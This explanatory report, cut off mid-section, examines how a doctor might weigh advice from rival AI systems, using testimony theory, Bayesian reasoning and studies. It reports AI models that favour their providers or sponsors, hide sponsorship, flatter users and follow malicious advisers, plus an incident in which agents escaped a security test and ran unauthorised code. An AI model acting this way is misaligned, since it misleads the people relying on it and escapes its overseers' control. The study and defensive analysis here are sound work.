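# Learning the truth from several AI informants with differing interests

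## The problem of relying on several AI informants

People often consult AI systems about things they do not know and cannot easily check. They must then decide how far to believe the answer, which is harder when the system, or a company behind it, stands to gain from one answer over another. Asking several systems may help, though each makes its own mistakes and may have its own stake in what the person does next. Two older fields bear on this problem. Philosophers who study the epistemology of testimony examine when someone is justified in believing something on another's word. Economists who study strategic communication use game theory to work out what an adviser with a stake in the outcome will say and how a listener should interpret it. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, now add evidence of how AI advisers actually behave.

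Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts. They note that language models now do part of this work by selecting the information that reaches people and giving specialised advice, and that the models may increasingly draw on other AI systems to do it.

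Different fields use different words for the same roles, so this report uses the following terms. The *principal* is the party who knows less, forms a belief and acts on it; economists often say receiver, and AI researchers say user or judge. An *informant*, also called a sender, expert or adviser, is an AI system (in the older theory, a person) that knows something the principal does not and reports on it. The *state* is the fact that the principal wants to learn. An informant's *bias* is the gap between the action it wants the principal to take and the action that is best for the principal. If the action is a dose, the bias is a number, written *b*. For example, an informant that favours 25 mg when 20 mg would be best has *b* = 5 mg. Saying that an informant "wants" an action means that its reports push the principal towards that action, and does not imply that it has a plan or an inner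 life.

### A doctor, two drugs and three AI systems

A doctor must choose between drug A and drug B for a patient. The state is which drug works better for this patient. The doctor has read a few of the trials and asks three AI systems, Alder, Birch and Cedar, which have access to far more of the evidence. The maker of drug A pays for Alder, the maker of drug B pays for Birch, and hospital subscriptions pay for Cedar, which takes no money from either company. Alder and Birch both favour the better treatment when nothing else is at stake, but each is also biased towards its sponsor's product.

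The scene adapts one from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to motivate a theorem about competing AI providers. The paper sets the scene in the near future, but parts of it already exist. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), about 650,000 American physicians use a chatbot called OpenEvidence to help decide on treatment. The company counted nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. The core product is free to doctors and funded by advertisements from drug and medical-device companies. This gives OpenEvidence the same kind of incentive as Alder, though it isn't evidence that the chatbot's answers favour advertisers.

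### Where an informant's interests come from

The most obvious source of differing interests is the business of the company that provides the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested for this in programming, where a model writing code often has to pick a commercial service for storage, translation or messaging. Because some services are picked often simply for their popularity, they gave the same tasks to ten models whose providers had ties to one of the competing services and compared their picks with those of three models whose providers had none. Six of the ten favoured the affiliated company by a statistically significant margin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most, choosing Google services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did. This gap grew to 39.2 points when the models worked as agents, building a ten-file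 program over many steps. Listing the rival services in the prompt did not reliably reduce the effect.

Catal and colleagues warn against inferring intent from these numbers. A training set containing a lot of the provider's own documentation might produce the same bias as a deliberate decision to favour the provider. Either way, the model makes a biased choice for the user, who may not have asked it to choose at all. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, had already found models replacing the services in a user's existing code without being asked.

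Advertising gives a provider another reason to care what its model recommends. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A French account of the same study, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), adds that the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it, and that the effect varied widely by provider: more than 20 points for each Gemini model, between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. Only about 30% of responses mentioned the advertisement. It shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable ones, so a doctor checking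 the answer against clinical guidelines would have found nothing wrong. The test was a simulation with one advertisement placed directly in the prompt, and it does not show whether such answers change what doctors prescribe.

The company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, and it has its own interests. It can write those interests into the system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, without insisting, that the model give priority to sponsoring airlines, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

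Some models praised the sponsored option in warmer language, some left out prices that would have made it look bad, and several usually failed to disclose the sponsorship. The models rarely stated anything false about a flight, so a principal who checks each sentence for truth would miss most of this bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products on all of them, except for products that would harm the user.

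A third source of bias is training that makes models agreeable. Much of this training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. The resulting habit of telling users what they seem to want is called sycophancy. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test of it. Researchers first confirmed that the models could match brand-name drugs to their generic equivalents. They then asked for notes such as one telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead, which is the same drug. The GPT models complied every time, and the most resistant model, which its developers had designed to withhold medical advice, complied 42% of the time. This kind of bias is awkward for the doctor because it has no fixed direction. If the question hints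 at a preference for drug A, all three systems may favour A, whoever pays for them.

Goals can also arise by accident. Collina and colleagues suggest thinking of training as a random process in which developers try to give a model the user's goals. They perhaps succeed on average, but any single model's goals may be very different from the user's. One known cause is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task with bad associations can produce bad behaviour far outside that task. *DeepSeek for healthcare* mentions it when discussing models aligned with a state's interests. A bias of this sort would not appear in any contract or system prompt, so Cedar's clean funding does not rule it out.

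It is unclear how much of this happens in medical products now on the market. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, searched for evidence that deployed health assistants favour options linked to their owners and found none that established it. One study they cite found chatbot answers less commercially slanted than ordinary web search. They did find ample evidence that the answers can be controlled from outside. In one experiment, hidden instructions made general-purpose models produce health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses. The doctor should probably treat Alder's funding as a reason to examine its reports more closely, but the funding does not show that any given recommendation is wrong.

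### Three ways for reports to fail

Suppose that drug B is in truth better for the patient, and that Alder recommends A.

Alder may have made an honest error. Perhaps it misread a trial, or the published trials are misleading. Its report is then the best it can do with the information it has, and changing its incentives would not improve the report. The doctor needs more information, or an informant that makes different mistakes.

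Alder may instead be biased, recommending A even though the evidence available to it favours B. More medical knowledge would not fix this, and might even make Alder better at arguing for the wrong drug. The doctor has to counter the bias by discounting what Alder reports in A's favour, asking for evidence that anyone can check, or consulting an informant with the opposite interest. It can also be difficult to tell that the problem is bias. *DeepSeek for healthcare* points out that better data and algorithms can partly correct unintentional bias, while deliberate manipulation may be extremely hard to identify.

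Collusion is coordination among informants that serves them and harms the principal or breaks the principal's rules. Suppose the two drug makers have divided the market, with this disease going to A and another to B, and have set up their systems to match. Birch now recommends A as well. The doctor, who had counted on Birch to argue for B, sees two rivals agree and takes that as strong evidence. Consulting more systems that are part of the arrangement would make this misleading agreement look even stronger. The remedy has to target the coordination itself, for example by keeping the informants from communicating or by giving one of them an incentive to break the agreement.

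These failures can look identical to the doctor, and confusing them does harm. Averaging the reports of colluding systems makes the doctor more confident in a falsehood, while treating an honest mistake as bias throws away good information. Models can also agree without coordinating. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in which five AI models all leaned towards familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The study linked this pattern to name recognition and online visibility, and no payment or coordination was needed to produce it. Such correlated errors, in which different models tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same way, are honest errors that look like collusion from outside.

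### Belief, evidence and equilibrium

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a report should change a belief. The principal starts with a *prior belief*, the probability they give to a claim before hearing the report. Suppose the doctor, from their own reading, puts the chance that drug A is better at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. The report's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds of the *updated belief*.

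Suppose Cedar recommends A in 80% of the cases where A is better and in 20% of the cases where B is better. Its recommendation of A then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. This moves the odds that A is better from 1:2 to 4:2, so the probability rises from 33% to 67%, and the doctor should prescribe A if the two mistakes are equally bad. Alder, which has a sponsor, recommends A in 90% of the cases where A is better and in 60% of the cases where B is better. Its recommendation of A has a likelihood ratio of only 90/60 = 1.5. This moves the odds from 1:2 to 1.5:2, so the probability rises only to 43%, and the doctor should still prescribe B.

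The ratio depends on what the informant recommends, so the same informant can give weak evidence in one direction and strong evidence in the other. If Alder recommends B, against its sponsor's interest, the ratio is 10/40, or one quarter, and the chance that A is better falls to 11%. A recommendation of B from Cedar would have the same effect.

These calculations take Alder's habits as given, which is often questionable. The maker of drug A can change those habits, and what it gains by doing so depends on how doctors respond. If Alder reports honestly and doctors follow its advice, the maker could sell more by having Alder recommend A to everyone, as long as doctors kept following the advice. But Alder's recommendation would then be equally probable whichever drug is better, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, and doctors would do best to ignore the recommendation and rely on their priors.

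At that point nobody can improve matters alone. A doctor who started listening to Alder again would learn nothing, and a maker who changed Alder's reports would find no one listening. A situation in which no party gains by changing its behaviour alone is an *equilibrium*. An equilibrium can last among parties who understand one another's incentives, and it may be bad for all of them. The concept is less reliable for predicting what will happen next week, because doctors who have never heard who pays for Alder may trust it for years.

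Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies that design the models as the strategic parties, although they allow that the designers might one day be AI systems themselves. A deployed model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) does not work out a new sales strategy for each doctor.

### What another informant can add

With only Alder to consult, the doctor has one recommendation and must guess how much to discount it. Birch and Cedar could improve on that in different ways, but each way depends on a condition that may not hold.

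Another informant can serve as a check. If Alder cites a trial in which drug A kept patients out of hospital, Birch may point out that the trial excluded anyone over seventy. This helps a doctor who can look up the trial, or at least judge which informant has the stronger argument. Otherwise, the doctor just has two unsupported claims instead of one.

Even a system with no special insight can help if its errors differ from those of the other systems. If Cedar and Alder learned from different sources, they are less likely to share a misreading, so their agreement is stronger evidence. But the doctor cannot tell from the answers how different their errors are, and two products with different brand names may run on the same underlying model.

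Birch also has an opposed interest, because the maker of drug B would like the doctor to hear whatever Alder leaves out to protect the sales of drug A. But the two companies are opposed only on the question where they compete. Both would rather sell a drug than see the patient recover without one. In Collina and colleagues' version of the example, the sponsors' leanings similarly cancel out only if all the relevant drug companies take part in the market. If the best treatment were a cheap generic with no company behind it, neither Alder nor Birch would have a commercial reason to mention it.

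## Deciding which informant deserves belief

Suppose Alder recommends drug A, Birch recommends drug B, and the doctor cannot tell from the medical evidence alone which is right. The doctor could instead judge the informants. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that requires, even in the simpler case of a single speaker whom nobody contradicts.

### Whether someone's word is a reason by itself

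Reductionists, from David Hume to Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, from Thomas Reid to C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt (a *defeater*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main objections to non-reductionism and reductionism. Critics of non-reductionism think it permits gullibility, since it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger simply because nothing counts against the blog. Critics of reductionism think it asks too much. Most people have checked very little of what they have heard about history or biology, and if they check one speaker against another, they are relying on testimony again. Three-year-olds have checked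 almost nothing, yet they seem to learn from their parents. Some reductionists respond by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject, rather than reasons to trust testimony in general. Fricker exempts young children even from this requirement.

Part of Reid's case does not carry over to AI. Reid thought humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. A language model's dispositions come from its training and its deployer's instructions, so whether it tends towards the truth is an open question for each model. Both camps would give the doctor the same advice about Alder, because knowing who pays for it is already a defeater. They would disagree about Cedar if the doctor had heard nothing for or against it.

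Neither view settles a contradiction between informants. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a default right to trust is "of no help whatever" when two experts conflict. The doctor may have an equal right to believe Alder and to believe Birch, but cannot believe both. The doctor has to use evidence about the informants to choose between them. In Goldman's example, a driver resting with closed eyes may well believe someone nearby who is describing the passing cars, until the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

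### A novice and two experts

Goldman asks whether a novice can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert. In Goldman's main sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense that Goldman also allows, an expert knows the evidence and the state of opinion but may be wrong about the main question. An AI system could easily be an expert only in this weaker sense. Alder might summarise every trial of both drugs accurately and still be wrong about which works better.

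The doctor can use conditions they know well to test all three systems, but they are consulting the systems because this case is beyond them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that someone in this position might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments give a novice limited help because most of the premises in a technical argument are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Still, if one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached witness has that too.

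With language models, even the pattern of replies is weak evidence. A model can produce a plausible rebuttal to almost any claim in seconds, so the doctor would see one whether the claim was true or false, and the rebuttal's likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research showing that users may still take fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it does not reflect accuracy. The useful part of the argument is what the doctor can check, such as whether a cited trial exists and whether it enrolled patients like this one.

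When another AI system agrees with a claim, its agreement adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false, so a system that merely repeats another adds none.

The doctor can also rely on third parties to appraise an informant. For people, these appraisals are mostly degrees and licences, which Goldman treats as a sign that established experts think the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores, a hospital's own evaluation or a regulator's approval. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that the doctor must then decide which appraisers to trust.

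An exam score is weaker evidence of an AI model's untested abilities than of a person's. A medical exam tests a small part of what a physician needs to know, and it works because someone who has learned that part has usually learned much of the rest. Karnatak and colleagues note, however, that AI models may perform impressively on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on adjacent ones.

Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that any company distorted its results, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. But Goldman argues that a novice with no other evidence is justified in trusting an expert with no known bias more than a rival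 with a clear one.

This would favour Cedar over Alder, but it would not help the doctor choose between Alder and Birch, whose sponsors have the same kind of stake. The cancer figures also give reason for caution about Cedar, because a system that takes no money from drug companies may still have learned from trials they paid for, and would then repeat any slant in those trials. Goldman thinks bias across a whole field matters more than payments to individuals, partly because novices find it harder to see.

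### Track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. Judging an expert's past answers seems to require the expertise the novice lacks, but Goldman replies that a question can be out of reach at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again. If an expert keeps getting such things right when there were countless possible answers, luck is a poor explanation for their success.

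Luck is a more plausible explanation for a good record when there are only two drugs to choose from. An informant that guessed would be right half the time and would get at least seven out of ten cases right about one time in six. Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. A patient who recovers on drug A might have recovered sooner on drug B. Levy makes a similar point about car repairs, where new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

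A long and accurate record can still mislead if it comes from the wrong questions. The doctor can score an informant only on questions whose answers are known, and the present question is not one of them. An informant's skill or impartiality on those questions may not carry over to this one. Alder's sponsor has no stake in most of the questions a hospital would use as a test, such as the correct dose of an old generic. Alder could answer all of them correctly and still favour drug A when that drug's sales are at stake.

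Even a test on the right disease might miss a bias like the one in Shryock's account if it checked only for errors, because that bias shifts choices among acceptable treatments. A better test would use past comparisons in which the sponsor's drug later turned out to be worse. The results would apply only to the version tested, since a provider can change the model or its instructions without changing the product's name.

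Relying on track records can also make a community less accurate, and better records would not solve this problem. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and could see everyone's complete record of predictions. They then combined their own evidence with the average opinion of the scientists who had the best records so far. Their average accuracy was lower than that of a community whose members ignored one another. The scientists consulted most were also less reliably the most accurate.

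Huang traces this to early luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and the others move towards their opinions. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, their records no longer show which scientists are better. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty tosses before consulting anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose whom to consult at random.

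The simulation models scientists who learn from one another while gathering their own evidence, so it does not show that an outsider should ignore track records. Huang also discusses more optimistic models, including one by Gerhard Schurz in which a complete novice follows whichever experts have done best so far. In that model, the novice can at best match the best expert. For the doctor, the simulation is mainly a reason not to rely on a short record, and to be careful if the AI systems have been learning from whichever of them was ahead.

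### The case for giving up the search

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem. People do use Goldman's criteria, and Levy agrees that they are the right ones. But in a lasting dispute, applying them properly takes expertise. To know whether a consensus is good evidence, a novice must judge how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which varies by field. To weigh interests, the novice must decide whether a government grant distorts research as much as an oil company's money does. Levy compares this to *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field judges questions in another. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices who attempt the same thing can hardly be more reliable.

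Levy argues that the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the people they certify, and someone who trusts a rival set of institutions will trust the people those institutions certify. Telling the second person to check credentials will not help, because both already use credentials in the same way. Levy would rather change the environment so that the signs people already rely on correlate with reliability. Levy's model is the growth of trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules once buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

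A reviewer suggested to Levy that novices could at least look for a long tradition of training and citation behind genuine experts. Levy answers that this exposes cranks but not skilled imitators, who can recruit people with real credentials. Goldman's paper contains a partial reply, since he claims only that novices can sometimes verify a record, and that this weakens the case for complete scepticism without removing it. Levy accepts that reminders to check credentials and funding are sometimes useful to people who already trust the right institutions.

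Levy's argument is strongest for public controversies in which one side works to look like the other, and a drug maker with a persuasive chatbot could create one. But AI informants are easier to test than human experts, which helps Goldman's case. Goldman notes that a juror has no opportunity to collect the records of two expert witnesses. A hospital can put the same thousand questions to Alder, Birch and Cedar in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time, and repeat this after every update. The doctor has no time to do this alone and would have to trust whoever did, which is close to what Levy recommends.

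### Testimony or instrument reading

So far the discussion has treated AI systems much like human experts. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, presents choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" as a counterpart to the old problem of choosing among human experts, but notes that the usual concepts were made for people. Whether AI output is testimony at all affects how much trust it should get at the start. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe testimony by default, whereas people normally want evidence that an instrument works before they rely on it.

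Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that AI output is not testimony. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as an action the speaker must answer for. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it responsible for the worth of its output either. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* reaches the same conclusion and stresses how often people must defer to one another's assertions because they cannot check them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the slightly softer view that a model trained on text inherits some products of human testimony, but not the standing of someone who takes responsibility for a claim.

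The natural alternative is to treat the output as an instrument reading. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) gives the example of a thermometer, which people check for calibration and not for honesty. Petruzella observes that most people instead argue with chatbots, accept their corrections, cite them and get annoyed when they are evasive. The evidence for this is informal, and Petruzella allows that some researchers and developers consistently treat the output as data to verify. Even if most people do behave this way, that doesn't show they are right to.

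Other philosophers want to change the categories. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends a notion of "technological testimony" that does not take humans as the standard. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with both the instrument and testimony categories and proposes a new classification of the beliefs people get from conversational AI.

Whether Alder is called an instrument matters less to a doctor who wants the truth about two drugs than the dispute might suggest. A likelihood ratio depends on how reports vary with the facts, whatever produces the reports. The label also does not remove Alder's bias, since a manufacturer can build a gauge that reads high.

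The label matters more for accountability. A human expert who misleads a patient can lose their licence or a lawsuit, which is part of the reason to believe them. If Sparrow et al. are right, we lack this reason to believe AI output unless the law or a contract makes a person or company answerable for it. Karnatak and colleagues set conditions that do not require a model to have beliefs or intentions. They say a system should be accurate, make clear where its competence ends, let users inspect and contest the basis for an answer, and take account of what users themselves know. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to want these features, which is that output resembling human judgement leaves users to evaluate it but also makes that evaluation easier to skip.

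Asking Alder whether it is biased would also be an unwise way to settle the matter. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in what AI systems say about their own inner states. If training shapes these statements, neither a denial nor an admission can be taken at face value. The same reasoning applies to a system's claim that its sponsor does not influence its answers.

### How AI agents treat a malicious adviser

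The principal may itself be an AI system. If a doctor has an agent consult Alder and Birch and report back, the agent has to decide whom to believe. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this. The study was motivated partly by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test. One agent had ruled out harming real systems in its written reasoning, but it ran unauthorised code after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board.

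Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models as agents on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses (4 tasks), picking the best of four sale listings when one was a scam (10 tasks), and choosing which of four code changes would safely fix a vulnerability (10 tasks). Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave the agent one or two sentences of advice at each step. It had secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that the advice came from an external adviser.

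Without advice, the agents solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered it to 30.6%. In the sales task, malicious advice lowered the rate to 21.7%, slightly worse than picking a listing at random. In one example, a vintage car was offered at about half the price of similar ones. The malicious adviser presented the price as a saving, while the helpful adviser presented it as a reason for caution.

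Agents that did better alone were not clearly better at resisting bad advice. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 pairings of model and task, too few to rule out a moderate link.

The agents seemed able to judge the advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the action the adviser proposed, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models trust too readily, and suggest that training them to satisfy users may be the cause. The averages are consistent with excessive trust but do not prove it, because a model might have rated the bad advice poorly in the tasks where it resisted and well in the tasks where it gave in.

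Robinson and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be manipulative. The second, a program they call a *vigilance harness*, keeps the adviser's argument away from the agent's own decision by making three separate calls to the model. One extracts the action the adviser wants, another rates that action without seeing the argument, and the last picks an action as if there were no adviser.

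The harness also keeps a running estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1. If the model gives the proposed action a rating of *v*, the harness treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of that rating from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives an updated probability *P* that the adviser is helpful, and λ moves part of the way towards it:

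λ(new) = λ + 0.5 × |*v*| × (*P* − λ)

When the adviser and the agent choose differently, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. If λ starts at 0.5 and the model rates the first piece of advice at +0.5, then *P* is 0.75 and λ rises to about 0.56. An agent with a τ of 0.7 would still keep its own choice.

| Average share of tasks solved | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
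|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness protected the agents well, but mostly by making them ignore advice. If helpful and malicious advisers were equally common, agents using it would solve about 70% of the tasks, slightly fewer than agents that ignored all advice. Unprotected agents would outperform those that ignored all advice only if more than about two-thirds of their advisers were helpful. The harness also depends on the models rating moves accurately. In a further test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models rated bad moves less accurately, and the simple warning worked better than the harness.

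Both remedies make the agent rely more on its own judgement, which Goldman's novice lacks. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2, as one might for an agent with little ability, the harness followed the malicious adviser almost every time and the agents solved 1.4% of the tasks.

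## How much agreement between models is worth

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all recommend drug A. How strongly their agreement supports A depends on how often all three would have recommended it if drug B were better. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the sponsors for now. We assume that each system is right 80% of the time, whichever drug is better, and that the doctor initially thinks either drug is equally likely to be better.

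### Combining the reports

Each recommendation of A then has a likelihood ratio of 4, as Cedar's did before. The doctor can multiply these ratios if the systems err independently, meaning that someone who already knew which drug was better would learn nothing about one system's answer from hearing another's. The combined ratio is then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 64/65, or 98.5%.

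The same rule applies to informants of unequal quality. On a question with two possible answers, a system that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, while one that is right 58% of the time has a ratio of about 1.4. Seven independent weaker systems would have to agree to outweigh the stronger one.

If the three systems are one model under three brand names, the first answer determines the other two, so the combined ratio stays at 4 and the probability rises only to 80%.

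Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that with probability 0.6 all three share a single draw, so that they are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. Then:

P(all recommend A, if A is better) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8³ = 0.685

P(all recommend A, if B is better) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2³ = 0.123

The ratio is about 5.6, and the doctor's belief rises to about 85%. Agreement loses most of its value because the systems now make a unanimous mistake in 12.3% of cases, compared with 0.8% if they were independent.

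Adding more informants can make this worse, as the next table shows.

| Chance that all share one draw | Belief in A if three agree | Belief in A if ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 81% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

Ten independent systems, each right 80% of the time, would all be right only about 11% of the time. When ten systems agree, their answers more likely came from a common source. If the chance of a common source was 60% beforehand, it is 93% after ten identical answers. This calculation simplifies by assuming that the systems either all share a source or all answer independently, but it shows why the doctor should ask where the answers came from when a large panel agrees perfectly.

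### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, this chance is above one half whichever option is correct, and the votes are independent given the correct answer. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 99.6% of the time in a group of fifteen.

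In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain why the independence condition rarely holds. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if something besides the truth influences all of them. Their example is a courtroom where sunny weather makes jurors think better of the defendant. Even if we know the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the weather is sunny, so we should think another juror is more likely to acquit too.

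For AI systems, the common cause might be a web page, a textbook or a slanted trial that all of them learned from.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore offer a different theorem, in which votes are independent only once we fix both the correct answer and all the common causes. A problem is easy if the shared evidence points towards the truth and hard if it points away, as when a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. In the simplest version, each voter is right with probability *p* on easy problems and 1 − *p* on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy.

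Suppose that 87.5% of problems are easy and *p* is 0.9. One informant is right 80% of the time, as before, and a majority of three is right about 85% of the time. However many informants the doctor adds, the majority will never be right more than 87.5% of the time. The extra informants cancel out individual slips, but they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

Larger groups can do worse even when most problems are easy, if informants' accuracy is not equally far from one half on easy and hard problems. Suppose that 60% of problems are easy, and that each informant gets 99% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. One informant is right 77% of the time, but the accuracy of a majority vote falls towards 60% as the group grows, because the majority in a very large group gets nearly every hard problem wrong.

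### Followers who agree whatever the truth

Common causes are one source of dependence, and copying is another. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks what a follower's agreement adds for a novice who has already heard the guru. If X is the guru and Y is the follower, Y's agreement multiplies the novice's odds by

P(Y says A, given that X says A and A is better) / P(Y says A, given that X says A and B is better)

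For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for someone who follows the guru 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. By this reasoning, a small group of independent experts can outweigh a much larger group of followers.

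Y's agreement does count if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong. Y might have separate evidence, or might examine X's reasons and look for objections. Suppose that a second system reviews Cedar's answers and agrees with all of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. Its agreement has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. Multiplying this by Cedar's ratio of 4 gives 8, which corresponds to a belief of 89%. A fully independent system that was right 80% of the time would have brought the belief to 94%.

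David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) calls Goldman's claim the non-independence principle and denies that it is true in general. (C. A. J. Coady, who writes on testimony, is a different philosopher.) Alves and Posselt set out the reply to Goldman in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Followers may defer to an expert because they know who is good at the subject. For example, people who cannot forecast the weather may still be good judges of forecasters, in which case their reliance on one forecaster is a reason to trust that forecaster.

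In a later book, Coady applied this to climate science, arguing that even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe. In *What to Believe Now*, a review of the book, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that accommodates much of what both sides say. Opinion B depends completely on opinion A if, before hearing either, we could be certain what B would be given A. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies Beth's exam answer after deciding that she is reliable. If we did not know what Chad would decide, the copied answer is evidence, because it shows that he judged Beth reliable. If we already knew that, the copied answer adds nothing, and we would have just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam.

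On this account, a follower's choice of whom to follow can be evidence, as Coady argues, but the repeated answer adds nothing further, as Goldman argues. If a hospital tested several systems and chose Cedar, that choice is evidence for Cedar's recommendations. A second product that only passes on Cedar's answers gives the doctor no additional evidence.

Barnett's test also applies to people who have never met. Suppose millions of people sex chickens by one method and a single person uses another. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the methods disagree about a chicken, each is equally likely to be right, because the millions were certain to agree with each other and so their judgements count as one. Similarly, two companies that never copied each other may have built models that reach their answers in much the same way.

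Occasional disagreement does not prove independence either. If Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite, their answers will differ one time in six, but someone who has seen Beth's answer still learns nothing about the exam question from Chad's.

### Measuring shared mistakes

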